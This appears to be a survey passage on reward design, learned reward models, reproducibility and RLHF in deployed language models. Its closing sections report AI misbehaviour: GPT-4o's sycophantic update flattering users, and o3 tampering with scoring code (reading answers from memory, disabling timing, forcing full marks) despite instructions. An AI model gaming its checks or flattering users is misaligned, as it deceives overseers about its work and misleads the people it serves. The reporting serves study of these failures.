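Another option is to keep the written reward but stop treating it as a complete statement of the goal. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as evidence about what the designer wanted in the environments she had in mind. Ratner and colleagues later used the same idea to combine several rewards. Working backwards from one written reward gives

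P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(true reward) × exp(β × R) / Z

R is the return that the behaviour the written reward leads to would earn in the training environment if the candidate reward were the true one. Z is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Without Z, a candidate could look likely just because it gives every behaviour a high score. β measures how reliable the designer is, as in Ratner and colleagues' formula.

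Suppose the delivery robot's engineer tested it only in dry rooms and wrote nothing about puddles. Her formula would have produced the same routes in those rooms whether crossing a puddle lost 50 points, made no difference or gained 50, so all three remain equally likely. The robot then meets a puddle on a 10-second direct route, with a dry detour of 14 seconds. Leaving the vase aside, these are the returns:

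| Value of crossing the puddle | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | −40 | 6 |
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| +50 | 60 | 6 |

The direct route averages 10 points, so a robot that maximises the average will drive through the puddle. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. The worst case is −40 for the direct route and 6 for the detour, so it takes the detour.

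The experiment used a grid world with dirt and grass on the training map and lava added on the test map. An agent that took the written reward literally entered the lava much more often than one that used the method. The method also worked when the agent had only 50 raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Both agents did worse when the reward relied on a program that sorted the readings into dirt, grass or target, because the program could mistake lava for the target.

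This caution also makes the robot avoid new things that are good. The method needs to know where the designer tested her reward, which is another reason to record where she tested it. The researchers chose the flawed rewards themselves, without human designers, and did not test a group of agents that learned only from feedback. Their results show that an agent can avoid some harm without new human input, but it can't find out what the designer thinks of puddles unless someone tells it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the agent's remaining uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

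### Changing the reward where comparisons disagree

The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, called preference-based reward repair, does ask questions. It trains an agent on the written reward and pairs its runs with runs from a reference policy, such as an older controller. The teacher's choices between them train a neural network that adds a correction *g*:

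corrected reward = written reward + *g*

The agent trains on the corrected reward, and the process repeats. To avoid damaging parts of the reward that already work, the method adds two penalties to the usual Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ₁ × average of [*g*(A)² + *g*(B)²] + λ₂ × average of *g*(preferred run)²

Here *g*(A) is the total correction to run A. The λ₁ term discourages any change to pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. For pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly, the λ₂ term discourages changes to the run the teacher preferred.

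In the earlier vase example, the formula gave run A 10 points and run B 6, but the owner preferred B because it kept away from the vase. The correction could put B two points ahead by adding 6 to B or by subtracting 6 from A. Adding 6 to B increases the loss by 36λ₂, while subtracting from A avoids this penalty, so the method tends to mark down the bad run. This helps when the written reward gives unwanted behaviour too many points, which is how most reward hacking happens. Both penalties shrink over time, so the method can still correct rewards with other faults.

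The experiments used four tasks with flawed rewards. Three were the traffic, epidemic and insulin problems that Pan and colleagues had studied. In the fourth, an agent had to water tomatoes but could visit a sprinkler that made dry ones look watered. The feedback-only baseline followed Christiano and colleagues and learned the whole reward from comparisons. The baseline without new feedback trained on the written reward but kept the agent's behaviour close to the reference policy.

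After two corrections, reward repair was ahead of every baseline on three tasks and level with the feedback-only method on the traffic task. By the end, it matched or beat every baseline on all four tasks, and its agents did better than the reference policy. The feedback-only method sometimes caught up, but its results rose and fell as more answers came in, so someone who couldn't measure the true reward wouldn't know when to stop collecting them.

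Another method corrected the same written rewards with the standard loss and compared only runs from the current agent. It performed worse, so starting from a written reward wasn't enough to get these results. Runs from a reference policy gave the teacher better runs to choose, which an agent that keeps repeating one bad behavior might never produce.

The researchers repeated each experiment only three times and used a simulated teacher for all the feedback. The teacher compared whole runs, which last up to 5,760 steps in the insulin task, and its answers followed the same Bradley–Terry formula that the learner assumed. Real people would find such comparisons much harder. The repaired rewards also worked for new agents trained with different random seeds, but in the insulin task, much longer training made the results worse. A repaired reward is also harder to inspect than the original because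 it includes a neural network.

### Corrected actions and an imperfect reward

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, leave the written reward unchanged and add corrections to single actions. A person watches a short stretch of behaviour, picks a moment and names a better action. The agent keeps an estimate Q of how good each action is, and the correction changes these estimates through the loss

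loss = max over all actions [Q(action) + margin] − Q(the person's action)

The margin is zero for the person's action and a fixed number for every other action. Suppose the agent values "right" at 5 and "left" at 4, the margin is 1, and the person says "left". The loss is (5 + 1) − 4 = 2, and it reaches zero only when the agent values "left" at least 1 higher than "right".

The agent then trains on the written reward with this loss still applied. Ordinary reinforcement learning carries the new estimates back to earlier moments, so one correction can affect the decisions that led up to it. To save human effort, the method also uses the choices of a recent copy of the agent as extra labels.

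The researchers tested the method on Atari games with simulated teachers, which labelled at most 1 per cent of the agent's steps. The table shows average scores on four games with the larger number of labels. The corrections-only column shows the better of two methods.

| Game | Written reward only | Corrections only | Both | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 2 | 25 | 62 | 66 |
| Seaquest | 707 | 790 | 1,275 | 1,072 |
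| Alien | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 2,909 |
| Hero | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 | 26,866 |

Combining the written reward with corrections usually helped. In Alien, corrections alone did just as well as the combination. In Hero, with fewer labels, the combination scored 17,863, below the written reward alone.

These Atari results are weaker evidence than they seem that feedback can fix a wrong goal. The simulated teachers had learned from the same simplified game score that served as the imperfect reward, so their corrections mainly helped the agent learn to play well sooner rather than giving it a different goal. The teachers also used their own estimates to find the agent's worst mistakes more precisely than a person watching the game could.

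A simulated highway was a better test, because most of the rewards there differed from the one used to train the teacher. Agents that received corrections drove roughly as well as the teacher under rewards of varying quality, while agents without corrections often ended up driving poorly. The method still worked when up to a quarter of the corrections were random.

Jiang and colleagues then used 500 corrections from real people in each of two tasks. In Pong, the combined method scored 7.8 points, compared with −11.3 for copying the corrections alone. In the highway task, the written reward penalised only crashes. With the combined method, the car drove fast and overtook others, a result the researchers never got from that reward alone. It crashed in 22 per cent of runs, compared with 41 per cent when it only copied the corrections.

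### How often people gave the feedback

Only two of these seven studies trained agents with feedback from real people. One used a single researcher's comments in Gran Turismo, and the other used corrections in Pong and highway driving. BIRD's raters judged agents only after training. The remaining studies used benchmark scores, language models or simulated teachers instead of people, or used no feedback.

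In the experiments on reward repair and corrected actions, combining a written reward with feedback generally worked better than using either alone. If a written reward is partly right, a few judgements about where it fails can steer an agent with less feedback than it would need to learn everything from people's answers. That conclusion rests mostly on simulated teachers, whose answers came from a reward the researchers already knew.

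These experiments also didn't give an engineer the same time to improve the reward by hand. In the highway task, she might simply have added a term rewarding speed to the formula, which only penalised crashes. The simulated teacher had learned from a reward that included such a term.

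## Replication and retraining of designed and learned rewards

Many of the results so far rest on very few training runs, sometimes only one. Chance strongly affects each run, because the program picks the network's starting weights and the agent's early actions at random. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so changing it gives a new run of the same experiment.

### The same written reward, run again

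*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) measured how much random seeds and other details affect results, using standard simulated robots with public, handwritten rewards.

In one test, they trained ten agents to control HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, using a standard algorithm called TRPO. Only the seeds differed. They split the runs into two groups of five and found a statistically significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016), although both had used the same method. There are 126 ways to split ten runs like this, and some splits will look more different than others, so the test shows what can happen but not how often. Still, papers at the time often averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best ones. With so few runs, a researcher could easily mistake a lucky seed for a better reward. (Seeds seem to have mattered far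 less on Wang, Tang and colleagues' key-and-door task.)

Different programs for the same algorithm also gave very different results. These are the average returns of three versions of TRPO with the same main settings:

| Program | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRPO code | 1,939 | 2,674 |
| rllab | 834 | 1,303 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 | 2,828 |

The OpenAI version did worst on one robot and best on the other. With PPO, another standard algorithm, enlarging the policy network's two layers from 64 units each to 400 and 300 cut the return on Hopper from 2,790 to 61.

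Even the scale of the reward can affect learning. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, but with the DDPG algorithm, multipliers below 0.01 could stop the HalfCheetah agent from learning. The effect varied with the robot and the network design. Comparisons don't determine the scale of a learned reward, so the team that trains the reward model has to choose one, and anyone repeating the work needs to know it.

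Training can also reproduce a return without producing the intended behaviour. In a swimming task, an agent that curls up and flails earns about 130 points, and its learning curve looks like successful training. Henderson and colleagues therefore recommend showing the trained behaviour as well as the returns.

Later work found more such details. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports more than 250,000 experiments in five environments. Performance depended surprisingly heavily on the range of actions that an untrained agent starts with. The paper also cites a study by Engstrom and colleagues, who concluded that details of the code explain most of PPO's advantage over TRPO. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examines sources of randomness one at a time. Removing all of them would let others repeat a run exactly,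 but that run might have been lucky rather than typical.

### Reproducing language-model training

Training a language model on human feedback adds two more things that others have to reproduce, the comparisons and the reward model.

ICLR Blogposts' *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes an attempt to repeat OpenAI's first experiments with this method, from 2019. On two text-style tasks, the new code produced almost the same learning curves as the original. Repeating the experiments took some investigation because OpenAI's code ran only with a very specific set-up and part of its data had been lost or corrupted. The team replaced that part with similar data.

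One difference was hidden in Adam, the routine that sets the size of each change to the network's weights. Adam divides by a quantity that includes a small constant ε. OpenAI had used the TensorFlow software library, and in the newer PyTorch library the same setting in effect becomes

ε × √(1 − β₂ᵗ)

where *t* is the number of updates so far and β₂ is usually 0.999. At the first update, this makes ε about 32 times smaller, which allows larger changes to the weights early in training. Two teams could therefore copy the same settings and still train differently.

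The team didn't reproduce the 2019 work on summaries. One run took almost four days and would have cost nearly $3,000 at the quoted price. The reward rose during training, but the text was poor. Given a post about a pregnancy and difficult relatives, the model repeated "We're dating now", and the reward model scored the output 2.09.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, succeeded with OpenAI's later summarisation experiment, from 2020. They first trained language models on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, then trained reward models on about 93,000 of OpenAI's comparisons. Finally, they used PPO to train the language models on

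reward = reward model's score − 0.05 × KL

KL measures how much the model's word choices have changed from those of the model before this last stage. The penalty discourages the model from producing text that the reward model can't score reliably.

The researchers list 25 details that others would need to replicate the work. For example, many programmers use the same marker for the end of a text and for the blank space after it. Training then ignores both, so the model may never learn to stop. Another detail is a square root that is in OpenAI's code but not in its paper. The researchers also had to infer that OpenAI reused posts, since training took a million examples and there were only 116,722 posts.

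The reproduction worked well for the larger models. GPT-3.5, as the judge, chose the best model's summaries over the human-written ones almost 80 per cent of the time. Both larger models also beat OpenAI's released model.

Two of the four runs with the smallest model failed, although they used the same comparisons and code as the other two. Their KL reached about 50 and 85, which lowered their reward by 2.5 and 4.25 points. Higher scores from the reward model more than offset this, so their total reward was higher than in the other runs. But their summaries ran words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred them to the human-written ones less than 20 per cent of the time.

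Testing the reward models on new comparisons would have given little warning. Across the four seeds, the small reward models agreed with people on 62.8 per cent of test pairs, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points.

### Training a new agent on a finished reward model

In most experiments on comparisons, researchers evaluate the agent trained alongside the reward model. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, instead froze finished reward models and trained new agents on them from scratch. A simulated teacher supplied all the comparisons, so the researchers could judge the new agents by the true reward.

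They first used HalfCheetah and varied how long the original agent practiced, up to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each amount of practice, they learned ten reward models and trained five new agents on each. The new agents used the same algorithm and environment as the originals, but started from scratch with a reward that no longer changed. When the original agents practiced longer, they performed better, but the new agents performed worse.

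McKinney and colleagues suggest that the clips were responsible. When the original agent practised for 8 million steps, most clips showed good running, and few showed how a bad gait turns into a better one. The reward model could then distinguish between good runs but gave little guidance to a new agent that was still moving badly. With 1 million steps, the clips covered a wider range of behaviour. They present this as a hypothesis, and they didn't see a significant effect of practice in a simpler grid world.

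A different problem arose in the grid world, which had two rooms joined by a doorway and rewarded the agent for being in the inner room. The original agents usually stayed there, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room. The network still assigned rewards to squares in the outer room, and some were high by accident.

When the reward model was a single network, some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to no reward. The researchers calculated the new agents' policies directly from the learned reward, so a weak learning algorithm can't explain the failures. When the reward model averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its original. The originals did about equally well with one network or five, so testing only the originals would not have revealed the difference between the reward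 models.

Averaging helps because the networks tend to make different mistakes. Suppose the inner room is worth 1 point per step and five networks assign a square in the outer room values of 3, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and −1. An agent trained on the first network alone would stand on that square. The average is 0.6, so an agent trained on all five would stay in the inner room. But averaging doesn't help if all the networks make the same mistake.

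Handwritten rewards can also fail with a new learner, as Booth and colleagues found when they changed the discount factor or the algorithm. However, they usually fail for a different reason than learned rewards do. The four numbers in the grid task stayed the same wherever the agent went, but learners differed in how well they could use them. In a reward model, the numbers may be wrong in places that the original agent rarely visited. A handwritten formula has gaps too, but whatever it leaves out usually counts for zero, whereas a network may assign it a high reward.

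This matters little to someone who wants only the original robot in the original room, because they can keep the trained policy and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues argue that such a method has learned a policy and shouldn't count as learning a reward. Their experiments used simple tasks and simulated answers, and the evidence for averaging comes from the grid world, so larger systems may need other remedies.

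### Asking other people

Both language-model reproductions reused OpenAI's comparisons, so they don't show whether a second group of people would have trained a similar model. Testing that requires repeating the feedback procedure with other people, not just using new seeds or new agents.

For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected new comparisons from about 100 paid workers who had no experience of reinforcement learning or robotics. They trained reward models on these comparisons and used the models to score recordings of behaviour. New agents then learned from the scored recordings without practising in the simulator, which gave them less opportunity to find and exploit errors in the reward model.

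The researchers did the same with a simulated teacher's answers and with the benchmark's handwritten reward. These are the average scores on nine tasks with running and hopping robots, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert's:

| Learning algorithm | Handwritten reward | Simulated teacher | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 82 | 74 | 73 |
| CQL | 78 | 51 | 50 |
| TD3BC | 76 | 75 | 52 |

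The handwritten reward worked about equally well with all three algorithms, while the crowd's reward models worked much better with IQL than with the other two. Three of TD3BC's nine scores with the handwritten reward match IQL's to two decimal places, which may be a copying error. The comparison favours the handwritten reward because the scores measure that same reward.

The crowd's mistakes can't explain most of the drop with CQL, since the perfectly consistent benchmark-based answers led to almost the same score. With TD3BC, a different network design raised the crowd's average from 52 to 72. A team repeating the procedure with other workers would therefore also need the original network design, or it might blame the workers for a difference the network caused.

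In five Atari games, agents trained on the crowd's answers scored higher than agents trained on the simulated teacher's. In three of them, the difference was tiny compared with the variation between runs. It was larger in Qbert (11,302 against 8,171) and Breakout (33.5 against 3.0), though agents trained on the written reward scored 79.9 in Breakout.

The driving tasks have a fairer measure, the share of trips that succeed. The average success rate was 71 per cent with the crowd's answers, 70 per cent with a handwritten reward and 63 per cent with the simulated teacher. The crowd's answers did better than the handwritten reward on a left turn (70 against 53 per cent) but worse on a straight road (62 against 71 per cent).

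The researchers had revised this handwritten reward several times, but it seems to have the fault that Knox and colleagues found in their audit. It gives points for distance travelled and subtracts 40 for a collision. It also adds 0.3 points per step for being in the right lane and subtracts 0.3 per step for time, so these two terms cancel out for a car in that lane. If the distance is in metres, a car that crashes after more than 40 metres scores higher than one that stays parked in the right lane. The crowd's answers therefore matched a reward that was carefully tuned but not necessarily sound.

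Yuan and colleagues' main experiments compare the crowd with a simulated teacher, not with a second crowd. Measures of agreement give some indirect evidence about what a second crowd would do. On the left-turn task, the workers' answers matched the experts' 98 per cent of the time after the experts gave the workers five worked examples and discarded answers from those who did poorly on test questions. The 98 per cent therefore measures how well the remaining workers adopted the experts' standard. Another team of experts might get the same agreement with a different standard.

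Without such filtering, agreement is usually lower. The ten people who compared Gran Turismo agents for Ma and colleagues agreed on 79 per cent of pairs. Suppose they all had the same standard and each applied it correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.79

which gives *p* ≈ 0.88, so each person would be wrong about one time in eight. But 79 per cent agreement could also mean that nobody made mistakes and any two people wanted different things in a fifth of the cases. Collecting more answers averages out mistakes, but it doesn't settle a disagreement about the goal. Asking the same people twice helps to tell the two apart, because a person with a firm but unusual preference will repeat it.

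The answers can also vary within one project. Huang and colleagues' largest reward model predicted 77 per cent of people's choices in one batch of OpenAI's comparisons but only 63 per cent in another. The batches may have involved different people, instructions or summaries, but OpenAI's limited documentation makes it hard to tell which.

### Comparing rewards without training an agent

Anyone can check the parked-car calculation for Yuan and colleagues' driving reward, because the whole formula fits in a table with eight rows. Their reward models can't be checked by reading them, since the connections between two layers of 256 units alone have 65,536 weights. Someone with the network could run it on a parked trip and a crash, but would learn only how it scores those two trips.

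Training an agent on a reward function is one way to evaluate it, but this is slow, and a bad result could come from either the reward or the learning algorithm. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) describes an alternative called EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020. EPIC measures the distance between two reward functions in two stages.

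The first stage removes potential-based bonuses, since these don't affect the best policy. For a move from state *s* to state *s′* by action *a*, it replaces the reward R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) with

R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + average of [γR(*s′*, A, S′) − R(*s*, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random. Suppose a reward consists only of a bonus for moving to higher potential, with γ = 1. The robot moves from a potential of 0 to a potential of 6, and the average potential is 4. The bonus for the move is 6. A random move from the new position earns 4 − 6 = −2 on average, a random move from the old one earns 4, and a move between two random positions earns 0. The result is 6 − 2 − 4 − 0 = 0, so the bonus disappears.

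The second stage calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves, and turns it into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that rise and fall together perfectly, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

EPIC can be inaccurate for learned rewards because it draws next states at random, and some may be impossible for the robot to reach in a single step, such as the other side of the room. The reward model wasn't trained on such transitions, so its output for them is likely to be arbitrary, and this error carries into the distance EPIC computes. DARD, a measure by Wulfe and colleagues, uses a model of how the environment works to draw next states that the robot could reach, or nearly reach. In a simulated navigation task and a robot-arm task, DARD predicted better than EPIC how well agents trained on learned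 rewards would perform.

EPIC and DARD both compare reward functions, but they suit different kinds of reuse. EPIC includes impossible moves in the comparison, so its result is meant to hold even if the environment works differently. DARD is more reliable for learned rewards, but it assumes the environment will stay much the same.

Both measures can miss a small error that an agent would exploit. Suppose a sample contains 10,000 moves, half worth 1 point and half worth 0, and a reward model is correct except that it gives one of the worthless moves 3 points. Leaving the first stage aside, the correlation is 0.998 and the distance only 0.03. An agent that could repeat that move would do nothing else. If the move isn't in the sample, the error won't affect either measure.

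The measures also do not account for how an agent learns. Two rewards that differ only in scale have a distance of zero, although Henderson and colleagues found that scale alone could stop an agent from learning. Adding a potential-based bonus also leaves the distance at zero, even if the bonus speeds up training.

Finally, EPIC and DARD measure the distance between two rewards, so researchers can't use them to check whether a reward model is right when nobody has written down the true reward. Researchers could use them to check whether two groups of people have taught similar rewards, which would be a useful test of the third sense of reproducibility.

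### What others need to repeat a result

The failures above suggest what researchers should release for each kind of result:

| Goal | Written reward | Reward learned from comparisons | Corrections applied to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the training | Full formula with units, discount factor and ending conditions; code, software versions, settings and seeds | The same training details, plus the clips, the answers and the code for the reward model | Code, settings and seeds; every correction with its time and situation |
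| Reuse the instruction | The learners and environments in which the designer tuned it | The network, its scale, the range of behaviour in the clips and the results of new agents | The trained policy and the situations that the corrections covered |
| Repeat it with other people | The brief, time and tools that the designer had | Instructions, examples, selection of clips and workers, and rules for discarding answers | Instructions, controls, step size and the teacher's practice |

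Recorded feedback is harder to reuse when people gave it during training. If a new seed sends the robot to the left of the vase instead of the right, the owner's original advice to go "further right" may no longer be good. The old comparisons are still valid for the old clips, but they may not cover what the new agent does. A run with a new seed may therefore need a person to watch and give feedback again, although an exact rerun can use the recordings.

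Researchers also need to release the runs that failed. Huang and colleagues published the trained models and training logs for all four seeds at each model size. If they had published only the best run of the smallest model, readers would not have known that the same procedure produced unreadable summaries half the time.

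## Evidence from deployed language models

Companies that sell chatbots publish much less about their training than Huang and colleagues did. But hundreds of millions of people use these chatbots, and they run into faults that wouldn't show up in a study with ten participants.

A language model writes an answer one word, or part of a word, at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next word is the action, and the whole answer is the run. People compare answers instead of video clips, and training the reward model and the policy then works much as it did in the robot experiments.

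Developers use human comparisons to train language models because nobody knows how to write the reward directly. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot. A program can check an answer about who is president of the United States, but there is no correct poem to check against. If an engineer rewarded rhymes, brevity and any mention of a fish, the model might learn to write short rhyming nonsense about fish. A reader can pick the better poem without explaining why. Lambert also warns that a reward model reduces many wishes to one number, and that people's preferences can shift while they label a long series of examples.

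### InstructGPT

OpenAI's language model GPT-3 learned to predict the next word on web pages, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. When someone asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it replied with three more story assignments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT by training it to follow instructions.

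About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, so ranking was a quick way to collect comparisons, though the pairs in one ranking overlap heavily. These comparisons were used to train a reward model. Finally, PPO trained the language model on the reward model's score minus a KL penalty.

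The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT had learned from both example answers and rankings, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the rankings. But the contractors also preferred its answers about 73 per cent of the time to those of a large model that had learned only from the example answers, so the rankings added a good deal.

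Ouyang and colleagues also partly repeated the procedure with other people. A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. In another test, reward models predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices made by contractors whose data they were trained on and 69.6 per cent of those made by other contractors, so much of what the models learned applied to other people too. But the second group came from the same suppliers as the first, and nobody trained a second InstructGPT on its answers.

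The feedback also had side effects. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. The researchers suspect the reward model learned to favour hedging because they had told the contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty. Training on feedback also lowered the model's scores on some standard tests of reading and translation, but mixing in some of the original next-word training reversed most of the drop.

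### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case, which it attributes to Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about feeling hungry and dizzy, and ChatGPT supplied them.

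OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. According to OpenAI, these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone wanting flattery. A user asks about a poor business plan, and the two signals score a candid answer and a flattering one out of ten:

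| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total at 80/20 | Total at 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

The flattering answer gets the higher reward once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight. This threshold is as hard to predict as the one in the vase example. People give the thumbs ratings, but the developer chooses the weights, so a mistake of this kind is partly a fault in a written formula.

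The update did well on automatic evaluations, but none of those that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. That trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and preferences between answers, which were much the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal and so were likely to have the same faults. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with users, and later called this "the wrong call."

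The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt (the instructions that the model receives before each conversation), which it says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Neither OpenAI nor its users had asked for this behaviour. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy, and users who pressed thumbs-up were rating a single answer, not choosing how the chatbot should behave for everyone. The chatbot had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so feedback can substantially change a model's behaviour for a very large number of people before anyone notices.

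OpenAI's tests missed the flattery. Wide use exposed it within three days but couldn't show what caused it. OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, it listed several changes that "may have played a part" and called this an early assessment. Neither account describes a version trained without users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or gives the weight of each reward signal. To train and test such a version, outside researchers would need those weights, the reward models and the users' ratings. The thumbs ratings plausibly caused much of the flattery, but OpenAI hasn't demonstrated this.

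### Letting a program check the answer

For mathematics and code, developers have returned to written rewards, because a program can often check whether an answer is right. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that were trained with such rewards.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with two reward rules. One rewarded correct answers. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a box so that a program could compare it with the known solution. In programming, a computer ran the model's code on a set of tests. The other rule rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning and its answer in separate, marked places, but neither rule covered how it should reason.

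The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm compared each answer's reward with those of the others:

advantage = (reward − average of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

Suppose four of 16 answers to a question are correct and earn 1 point, and the other 12 earn nothing. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

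During training, the model's success rate on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent without requiring people to compare pairs of answers.

Guo and colleagues give two reasons for not using a neural reward model for such questions. They had observed that large-scale training leads to reward hacking of these models, and retraining a reward model takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. As evidence of reward hacking, they show a training run in which the score from a helpfulness reward model rose while the language model got worse at programming problems from the contest site Codeforces.

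This is evidence against a learned reward, but not directly against human judgement. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3, another language model, compared. A reward model that learned from people might have had different faults, and the paper doesn't compare the two kinds.

With rule-based rewards alone, R1-Zero also wrote text that people disliked because it was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the second model, DeepSeek-R1, the team added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. People's preference for consistent language was easy to turn into a reward because a program can count words. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered the model's programming score.

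Helpfulness was harder, so the team used its reward model for it, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because more steps risked reward hacking. Over the final stage, the model's score on ArenaHard, a test of how well it answers general requests, rose from 76 to 92, while its AIME score barely changed. Some of the ArenaHard gain may be less impressive than it looks, because a language model judges the test and the team had used the same style of prompt when it asked DeepSeek-V3 to compare answers for the reward model.

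Another team could copy R1-Zero's reward rules from a short description, but not OpenAI's mixture of signals. The team would still need the same questions and tests, and enough money for the training runs. Guo and colleagues put the cost of training R1-Zero at about $202,000, so checking the result with five seeds would cost around $1 million.

### When models cheat the check

A program that checks answers is a reward function, and it can have loopholes. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems independently of their developers. In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring program calculated the right answer, then ran o3's code, compared the results and measured the time. o3 wrote code that searched the computer's memory for the scoring program's answer, returned it,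 and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. In other tasks, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always gave full marks.

METR found that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of its runs on one large set of tasks and in about 30 per cent on a second set, including every run of one task. The tasks in the second set were harder, and the model could read the whole scoring program, which may have made loopholes easier to find. METR's detection methods missed some cases, so the true rates may be higher.

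o3 could often tell what people wanted, whereas the agent that played CoastRunners had no way to learn what a race was for. After o3 produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. It cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the work as important research, though METR thinks it may have recognised that the situation was artificial. METR knows of only one person who cheated in a similar way on its tasks, although people could earn more money for higher scores.

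o3 earned no reward for its scores in these tests. METR infers that the model learned to cheat during training, on tasks that a program scored in a similar way. That is a reasonable explanation, but an outside evaluator sees only the finished model, so METR can't trace a particular habit to a particular reward. A smaller test of five models, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, also found that o3 cheated the most, often after instructions not to. It used another language model to judge what counted as cheating.

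Developers now test for this themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed reward hacking among the risks it evaluated in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.) *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for coding problems that have no honest solution:

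| Model | Cheated, no warning | Cheated, told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

The newer model cheated less and responded better to the warning, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem, though it still cheated one time in five even with an explicit instruction. All four rates are consistent with 40 attempts each. If there were 40, the models differed by only three attempts without the warning, which could easily be chance. The rates are also weak evidence about ordinary work, where most problems can be solved.

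### Rubrics

Many requests have no single right answer, but a good answer should still have certain features. For these requests, people can write a rubric (a list of criteria) and have a language model decide which criteria an answer meets. Suppose a user asks how to remove limescale from a kettle. The rubric might give 3 points for suggesting vinegar or citric acid, 2 for saying to rinse the kettle afterwards, 4 for warning against mixing vinegar with bleach, and 1 for staying under 150 words. A short answer that omits only the rinsing step scores 8 out of 10.

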